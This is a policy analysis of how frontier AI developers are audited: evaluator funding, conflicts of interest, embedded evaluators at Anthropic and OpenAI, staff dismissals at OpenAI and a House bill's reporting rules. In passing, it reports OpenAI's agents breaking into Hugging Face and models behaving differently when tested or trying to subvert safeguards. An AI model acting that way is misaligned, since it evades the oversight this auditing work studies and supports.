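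Trout (2024) proposes a public version, the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm they caused, even without negligence. Those training models above a threshold of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run, priced according to risk. Independent experts would help model the risks. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used, adjusted for better algorithms. Computing power is easy to measure, but if the fee depended on nothing else, careful and careless developers would pay the same for similar runs.

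The most obvious objection is that insurers know too little. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how the customers govern them, or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify what customers told them, so they priced the risk without doing much to reduce it. The CSIS paper mainly discusses businesses that use AI, but insurers can see even less of what happens inside a frontier developer.

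*Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that frontier companies would make poor customers. Most are large enough to go without outside insurance, and they understand the risk far better than any insurer. A law requiring them to buy insurance would overcome their lack of interest, but they would still know more about the risk than the insurer. To price the policy, the insurer would need the same access and expertise as an auditor.

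Insurers also care only about losses up to the limit of the policy. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million, and the insurer estimates a 2% chance of a $500 million accident and a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. But the insurer expects to pay $10 million for the accident and only $500,000 for the catastrophe, so its inspectors will focus on accidents. Raising the limit helps only up to the value of everything the insurer owns. Only a government could cover losses beyond that, which is the attraction of a scheme like Trout's, but a government that covers the losses has no competitors to push it to inspect well.

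An insurer would naturally respond to a bad finding by raising the premium, and a developer may be happy to pay $50 million more to release a model worth $200 million to it. Refusing cover would be a stronger response, and would stop the release if the law required insurance. But then a private company would be making a decision that many people would want a public authority to make. Developers could also look for a lenient insurer, though that insurer would at least be risking its own money.

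Insurance could play a more modest role, as it does for American nuclear plants, whose mutual insurer considers INPO's grades as well as its own inspections. An AI insurer could likewise buy or demand independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, sees insurers as one source of demand for audits, along with investors and big companies that buy AI models. Their demand would be useful, but if the developer met it by hiring its own auditor, the conflict of interest would return.

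### Who funds the evaluators now

METR, the best-known AI evaluator, uses none of these arrangements. It is funded mainly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR's list of donors gives no amounts. The UK's AISI is also a supporter, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical assistance. A developer in a dispute with the AI Office could point out that the regulator was paying the evaluator.

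METR also refuses donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?* page. It does accept free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use of their models. METR describes these as significant and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free use is hard to avoid when testing a model, but it is still worth money, and the company can stop providing it.

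By contrast, AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote frontier AI audits, raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Fortune reports that these donors are current and former employees below executive level, and quotes Brundage saying that they "know where the bodies are buried". They may well want stricter oversight than their employers do, but many probably also own shares in the companies. AVERI's other funders include Fathom, which promotes a market for private verification, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could gain business if audits became standard. Some of the money behind the campaign for audits therefore comes from organisations with a stake in its success, though this doesn't make AVERI's arguments wrong.

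Donations make an evaluator financially independent of the developers it evaluates, but they may not be enough to fund continuous audits of every developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the present funding brittle and warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* why the work is expensive. Developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers, and compete with those companies on pay.

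### Ties that payment rules leave in place

People who leave a frontier developer often keep shares in it. Suppose an auditor's employee holds $2 million of stock in her former employer, and a critical report would lower the company's value by 5%. Publishing it would cost her $100,000, whoever pays her salary. Shares in a rival would give her the opposite incentive. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer and should disclose their equity holdings. Disclosure alone is a weak remedy for individuals on an audit team, because readers cannot tell how far the shares influenced a judgement. Selling the shares or staying off audits of that company would be safer. Shares in a private company can be difficult to sell, so staying off the audit may be the only practical option.

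Because there are few experts, auditors can have personal ties to AI companies that are closer than financial ones. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, said that the investigation had ended before he joined the board. The marriage is not evidence that the report was biased, but neutral auditors must also be seen to have no stake, and some White House officials and AI executives already consider the existing safety groups too close to the companies.

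Staff also move between developers and auditors. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who recently left to work at METR. Someone who knows a developer's systems from the inside makes a better auditor, but may go easy on former colleagues or hope for a job there later. Anthropic suggests cooling-off periods, during which people may not move between the two sides. The field is so small that these could do real harm. A year's wait might keep a good engineer out of auditing altogether, and some of what she knew would be out of date by the time it ended. It would make more sense to let people join auditors freely, keep them away from their former employer's audits for a time, and restrict moves from auditors to developers, where the hope of a job could influence a report.

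Auditors who take no money may still want to be invited back, as evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. METR does not charge for its risk assessments, but it could not do many of them without the companies' cooperation. A legal right of access would remove most of this pressure. Until one exists, admitting several evaluators at once would help. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in 2026 that, according to Jefferson Public Radio, asked companies to give multiple groups the same access as their own safety staff. If one group softened its report, another might publish the problem. A company would also find it harder to explain dropping all of them after a bad finding than dropping one.

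The most disputed tie is a shared outlook. Critics object that some evaluators, including people at METR, are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. METR's website says that humanity could lose control of AI systems. People who believe this may look harder for danger and report it more readily. Donors who give because they fear a catastrophe may also lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding little danger.

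The same critics often say that evaluators are too close to the AI companies, which would bias them in the opposite direction. Different people could have these two biases, or one person could have both on different questions. A researcher might exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still trust the safety team at the company where her friends work. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

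Choosing auditors from outside this community would not guarantee neutrality. Booz Allen, which Curi mentions as a company that evaluates AI systems for clients, is a defence contractor with its own interest in staying on good terms with the government. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, which would replace ideological sympathy with commercial and national rivalry. A regulator could do better by assigning two auditors with different outlooks to check the same claim, but it would first need enough qualified people who disagree.

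## What auditors can see and publish

Two auditors with different outlooks can reach the same wrong answer if the developer shows both the same incomplete evidence. An audit depends on access, meaning what the auditor can see, and on editorial control, meaning who decides what the published report contains. A company can give auditors broad access but little editorial control, or the reverse. In the deterrence condition, access mainly affects the chance that the auditor finds a violation, and editorial control affects the chance that anyone outside the company hears about it.

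### From the public model to a desk in the building

Take again the claim that a model cannot seriously help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor with only the public model can disprove the claim by getting such help from it. Failing to get help proves much less. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past the filters, an auditor who makes 500 attempts still has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 3,000 attempts to cut that chance to 5%. Testers may not be able to make that many. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they sometimes get days instead of weeks, and often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

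If the company switches off the filters and supplies a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, the auditor can find out whether the model has the dangerous knowledge at all. If it doesn't, the claim no longer depends on the filters. The auditor may also need to fine-tune the model, or train it further on the task, because ordinary questions can miss some of what a model can do. Evaluators have known this for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement about early tests of GPT-4 by ARC, the group from which METR grew. The statement said ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the risks of the model OpenAI launched. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, so good results are weaker evidence than they seem.

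Internal records let the auditor check the company's account as well as the model. They can reveal that staff ran a test five times and reported the best result, or that the model has already misbehaved in ordinary use. In early 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers).

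An auditor may not know which records are missing. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had this problem when they investigated how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the two groups planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. A two-day investigation would probably have missed whatever was in the gaps. Auditors can also have too many records. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

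Employees can tell the auditor which of those documents matter and why managers approved a release despite a doubtful result. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Interviews are less useful when the company picks the interviewees, because it might leave out an engineer who objected to a release. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

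Embedded evaluators have continuing access inside a developer, not just for one test. They can watch managers make decisions instead of reconstructing them months later, and they can notice when engineers change a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to treat it as expired once those conditions change. Someone has to keep watching to notice those changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of whatever changes fast, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and periodic deep assessments of slower matters such as safety culture.

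Evaluators who stay a long time may lose their detachment. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, join the staff for drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic defends it by pointing to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks. One difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

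### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit justifies. The level depends on how much access the auditor has, how much the auditor takes on trust, and how much of the company the audit covers.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, which they propose as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At AAL-3, auditors assume even less and examine more of the company's systems and processes. At AAL-4, they can rule out deception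 serious enough to change the result.

For the weapons claim, an AAL-1 auditor could report that the system withstood a specific set of attacks, assuming the company had supplied the right version. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's process for deciding on releases was sound. Only an AAL-4 auditor could say that the company was not hiding worse results. More documents alone will not get an auditor to that level, because the auditor would have to know that the records were complete. METR and Redwood found gaps at OpenAI because the data they had looked incomplete, but a careful deceiver would leave no visible gaps.

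The arrangements companies and evaluators made later in 2026 do not match these levels exactly. METR's work inside Anthropic comes fairly close to AAL-2, because it covers incidents and company practices as well as models. OpenAI has opened up more of its training process than an AAL-1 auditor would usually see, but each of its evaluators studies one narrow subject and does not examine the rest of the company.

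### Who controls the report

Evaluators' contracts usually protect the developer's secrets. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on firms they work with, and AI developers have good reasons to want them. A report on weapons risks could help someone build a weapon, and an evaluator who moves on to a rival could take valuable methods with them.

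The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about safety. Suppose a company says it removed certain biology papers from its training data so that the model would never learn the dangerous parts. Its filtering method may be commercially valuable, but it is also the best reason to believe the claim. If the company redacts the method, the auditor can only tell readers that good evidence exists.

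A company has the most control when it can approve the whole report, because it can then block the report without giving an honest reason. A right to redact lets it remove only certain kinds of information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Under his proposal, companies could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves such a right at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That is too strict, since some details of a weapons test should stay secret. But "proprietary" could cover nearly everything a developer does, and Edwards expects political and commercial interests to determine what gets redacted.

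Two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

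On October 15, Anthropic announced terms that divide evaluators into three tiers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier also get access like an employee's. Newcomers therefore have the least freedom, although those without friends at the company may be the most willing to criticise it.

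OpenAI has a different rule for what employees tell Apollo. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and mistakes, but it may also keep an employee's account of a bad decision out of the report if no document supports it.

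The right to report a refusal partly makes up for this. If OpenAI attests to nearly everything and refuses once, readers will wonder what it is hiding. If it refuses often, they can learn little from any one refusal and have to judge the company by how often it refuses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an auditor's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Without that right, an auditor could publish a reassuring report but be unable to mention that the company had denied it access to the most worrying model.

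METR already includes a statement about redactions in its reports. In its study of the four companies' internal agents, it stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement covers only what the company removed from METR's text, so readers may be unable to check the argument even in a report with no redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a staff survey and internal tests. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

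Technology may eventually reduce the conflict by letting an evaluator test a company's model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AISI. It used GPT-2, a small and long-outdated model, and five rows of a public dataset in place of confidential biology questions. A later collaboration used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but the partners published the method without a score. These methods suit fixed sets of questions, but would be little help to an auditor who needs to read incident logs or ask an engineer why she ignored a warning. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read such material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise it.

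### An investigation by invitation

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far of what auditors can do with a company's consent. CNBC (2026) reports that OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor, and METR said it took no payment. OpenAI gave the investigators internal records of one of its most embarrassing failures, and they published a critical account of it and praised the access they eventually received.

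OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that they stood by their findings and that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

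METR had no fee to lose, so the payment reforms tested in Gujarat would not have removed this pressure. The two groups were also partly concerned for the public, because a harsh report that ended all such investigations could leave the public knowing less. But their concern gave OpenAI some influence over the report without OpenAI having to ask for anything.

### From pledges to contracts

On September 12, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow.

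Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in the open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for broad access, independent control of their findings, and protection from retaliation. On September 29, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House accord. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but contains no rules for the reviews. A company could hire a friendly firm for one small test and plausibly claim to have complied.

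The details therefore depended on individual contracts. Anthropic had named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator before the two had agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. The main arrangements were as follows.

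| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with agreed claims and models |
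| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of how trained models behave | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

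At Anthropic, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when a question requires it. The METR team also works behind an information barrier, so METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the team's material. Such barriers protect trade secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to compare companies, which is one of the main things outsiders can do better than insiders.

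OpenAI's evaluators also get unusually close access. ITPro quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and delaying publication so that the company can first respond to a problem. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation, which is important because many of the company's reassuring results depend on those tests.

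But thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, they can talk to only some employees, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour that would have included internal incidents, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something narrower. A six-week visit is hardly embedding in the usual sense. OpenAI connects the agreements to the White House accord, which asks for much less than Altman promised. It also describes them as a first phase, though whether they go further depends largely on the company. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the METR project extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step.

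### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while these contracts were under negotiation, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public. They insisted that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and said that researchers at OpenAI criticise the company freely. They also repeated the promise to embed outside evaluators. The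 Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

The researchers call the stated reason a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.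 Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next.

OpenAI said it did not want to argue about the case in public, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts. An employee may well have broken a reasonable rule, but a company may well use such a rule to get rid of a critic. Either way, the effect on audits could be similar, because an engineer who cannot tell which conversation with an auditor might get her fired will say as little as possible. Balesni said former colleagues feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

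A company that has done nothing wrong could reduce that fear fairly easily by writing down what employees may tell an auditor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. METR has proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff. The companies and evaluators had discussed having the developer's employees observe embedded teams as they worked. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying trade secrets, but few people would criticise their manager with an observer in the room.

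### A state evaluator that also needs permission

The British government funds AISI, so it does not depend on money from developers or donors. The government set it up in 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and other countries followed with their own institutes. AISI has never had a legal right to enter a company or demand a model. Companies voluntarily give it access before release, as they do with private evaluators.

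Companies have reasons to let AISI test their models. A government institute can draw on knowledge of weapons and hacking that private groups lack, and a company that cooperates with it may hope for lighter rules later. This cooperation has made AISI one of the most experienced evaluators in the world. But AISI cannot insist on more time, as the release of GPT-5.5 showed. Because it is publicly funded, it doesn't have to fear losing a client, but it depends as much as METR does on companies inviting it to test.

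### What a company can still withdraw

By December 2026, companies had voluntarily given outsiders access that few would have expected a year earlier. METR had desks inside Anthropic, Apollo had an agreement to study OpenAI's training process, and the public could read an outside account of the Hugging Face attack. Several evaluators had also won the right to complain publicly about redactions, so readers are now more likely to notice when a company hides a problem.

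The companies still decide whether audits continue and what they cover. OpenAI's second project with METR depends on the two agreeing on its scope, and a longer review by Transluce in early 2027 is only an intention. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once SecureBio has finished its current review. Anthropic may intend this simply as a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic in that review. A company can also limit auditing without breaking a promise, by letting a contract expire, moving a troubling model outside the agreed scope or offering interviews with less informed staff.

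Anthropic cannot take back a published report or make evaluators forget what they have learned about testing its models. Ending METR's access would also be conspicuous, since Amodei made the promise so publicly. But embarrassment is a weak restraint. OpenAI went ahead with its narrower agreements even though its dismissed researchers said they fell short of Altman's pledge.

Consent is also least reliable when an audit matters most, because a developer has the strongest reason to postpone an audit when it suspects its new model is dangerous and a rival is about to launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. An evaluator that loses its access can say so publicly if its contract allows, but it cannot make the developer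 restore that access.

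## How an audit finding reaches the regulator

An auditor with no power over a developer can still report its findings to an enforcer, if the rules allow it. A report may go to the developer alone, to both the developer and the enforcer, to the public, or to the enforcer only in an emergency. The choice affects how likely the enforcer is to learn of a violation and how much people are willing to tell the auditor.

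### Where a bad report can go

Suppose an auditor finds that a model's filters fail and that the model then gives serious help with a biological weapon. If the report goes only to the developer, the developer can start repairs that day, and its staff have little reason to hide anything from the auditor. AISI and CAISI have gotten developers to fix faults before release in roughly this way. But the developer also decides what to do when the repair would prevent the launch.

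If the enforcer receives the report at the same time as the company, the company cannot withhold it, and officials read the auditor's words before the company's lawyers have explained them. The drawback is that everyone at the company knows an official may soon read what they tell the auditor.

Publishing a finding puts pressure on the company from customers, insurers and the press. Caroline Siegel-Singh told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work, which would encourage more thorough reviews. But publishing a way past a weapons filter before the company has fixed the filter would help attackers. Software security researchers often tell the maker about a flaw first and publish it after a set period, such as 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. AI auditors could do the same with most faults, though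 they should never publish some details of a weapons test.

Under a rule that the auditor reports to the enforcer only when danger is imminent, most of what the auditor learns would stay confidential. But the enforcer would not hear about the smaller failures that often come before a large one, and would have to make its hardest decision while knowing little about the company.

### A bill that uses all four routes

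A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), combines these routes. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. On December 2, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the bill as a proposal.

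Trahan is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The July text would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but Trahan's version would let more protective state laws stand, according to a summary she released on November 19 (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

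If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry, and he could veto the bill. The steps described here come from the July text.

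That text sorts companies by size. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must hire a licensed IVO to continuously assess whether its safety measures are adequate. All "large" developers, those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

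The yearly audit report goes to the developer first. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the scheme. One clause gives the Under Secretary only the redacted report, but another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. Congress should settle this by requiring the full copy, because otherwise the regulator would know little more than the public.

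### One adverse report, day by day

The IVO's assessment reaches the regulator faster. In an invented example, the IVO completes its report on the failed weapons filters on June 1, and everyone takes all the time the bill allows.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| June 1 (day 0) | The IVO sends its report, with recommended repairs, to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously |
| June 15 (day 14) | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do |
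| June 22 (day 21) | The IVO sends the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| July 1 (day 30) | The developer files its response, the main findings and the IVO's opinion with the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

Simultaneous delivery on day 0 is the most valuable step. After that, the paperwork, including the IVO's opinion, passes through the company. From June 22 to July 1, the company could hold a signed opinion that its repairs are inadequate before the government has seen it. The company must eventually submit the opinion and could be fined for misrepresenting it, but having the IVO send it to both the company and the government would be simpler.

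The rule also covers only the finished report. The bill does not stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft, and auditors have a good reason to do so, since the company can correct factual mistakes. But METR and Redwood changed the emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's comments. If the enforcer also received the draft and the comments, a company could still correct errors but would find it harder to soften the conclusions.

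The company may keep selling the model during these 30 days unless the government orders it to stop. It may also have launched the model before the report arrived, because the IVO decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. If the IVO concludes that a change to a model invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must tell the company and the Under Secretary within seven days. The company then has 21 days to file its response.

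The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the repairs, but has no deadline for responding to the IVO's report. For the deterrence condition, the bill does much to ensure that auditors report what they find, but less to ensure that the enforcer acts on it.

The public may learn much less than the government. A developer can redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details and its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which plainly include a weapons filter. It must describe and justify each redaction. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems excessive, and the review can take another 30 days. The bill gives the IVO and outside researchers no similar right. It also exempts the government's copy from freedom of information requests.

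### What the auditor may refer and what it must

An IVO may, but does not have to, refer any violation of the bill's verification rules to the Attorney General and to the state attorneys general who have opted in. For example, it could refer a company that refuses to hand over records.

The IVO must refer a finding to the Secretary of Commerce when it determines that a model's protections fail in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must do so as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order against the model.

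The 72 hours start when the auditor reaches its conclusion, not when it sees the evidence. An auditor that wants to keep a client could delay its conclusion by running tests for two more weeks and still meet the deadline. The bill's rule for developers is stricter. They must report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it happened. The same wording would suit auditors.

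Auditors could also disagree about which risks are imminent. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An imminent one is "present or impending". On a literal reading, a model already on sale with broken weapons filters poses a present risk even if nobody is planning an attack, so the IVO would have to refer it. A lenient auditor might argue that the risk isn't imminent because no attack is about to happen. The Under Secretary could settle the question in advance by publishing examples.

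Many serious faults would fall under neither kind of referral. For example, a developer with careless safety tests may have given the IVO everything it asked for, and the danger may not yet be imminent. The Under Secretary would have the report, but no one would have to act on it. Fathom (2026), which welcomed the bill, asked Congress to let the government push companies to close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

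### What people stop telling the auditor

People tell an auditor less when an honest answer may lead to punishment, much as they say less to a mediator who may later rule on their dispute. An engineer who knows that her team never tested the final version of the weapons filter may answer only what the auditor asks.

The FRONTIER Act would give her good reason to be careful. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the IVO's supporting materials, which would presumably include interview notes. The IVO and the developer would have to keep those materials for at least five years. The Attorney General is the country's chief prosecutor, and the bill does not limit how prosecutors may use the notes.

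The July bill would not protect the engineer's job either. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill left them out. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says employees could still use the bill's confidential channel for reporting incidents, but "they just can't keep their job afterward". That is somewhat overstated, because California's frontier AI law protects employees who work on the most serious risks, unless the federal bill displaced that protection too. An engineer in a state without such a law would have less protection.

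The earlier deterrence example shows how much candour a government can lose before deterrence weakens. In that example, the auditor had a 60% chance of finding the violation. If it reported half of what it found and the enforcer acted on half of the reports, the developer had a 15% chance of paying a penalty. Suppose that simultaneous delivery makes the auditor report everything it finds, but also makes employees more guarded, which cuts the chance of detection to 40%. If the enforcer still acts on half of the reports, the chance of a penalty rises to 20%. Deterrence would weaken only if the chance of detection fell below 30%. The lowest acceptable chance is somewhat higher than that, since frank employees also help companies repair faults that nobody would have punished.

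Some evidence on this cost comes from psychotherapy. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, and many states adopted laws on warning possible victims. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states and estimated in 2014 that compulsory warning laws had raised homicides by 5%. Some patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study, and states differ in many other ways. Unlike a patient, a developer also can't stay away from a compulsory audit, although its engineers can still keep quiet.

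### Audits for the law and audits for show

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is concerned that companies will do the minimum to satisfy a legal requirement. This concern applies to whole organisations as well as nervous employees. Under the bill, a company could meet the 14-day deadline with a one-page statement of good intentions from its compliance department. The IVO must give an opinion on whether the plans are adequate, which is a partial safeguard, but a company may still fail to carry out an adequate plan. CDT's guidelines also recommend that audits examine incentives inside companies, which is hard to do unless employees speak freely.

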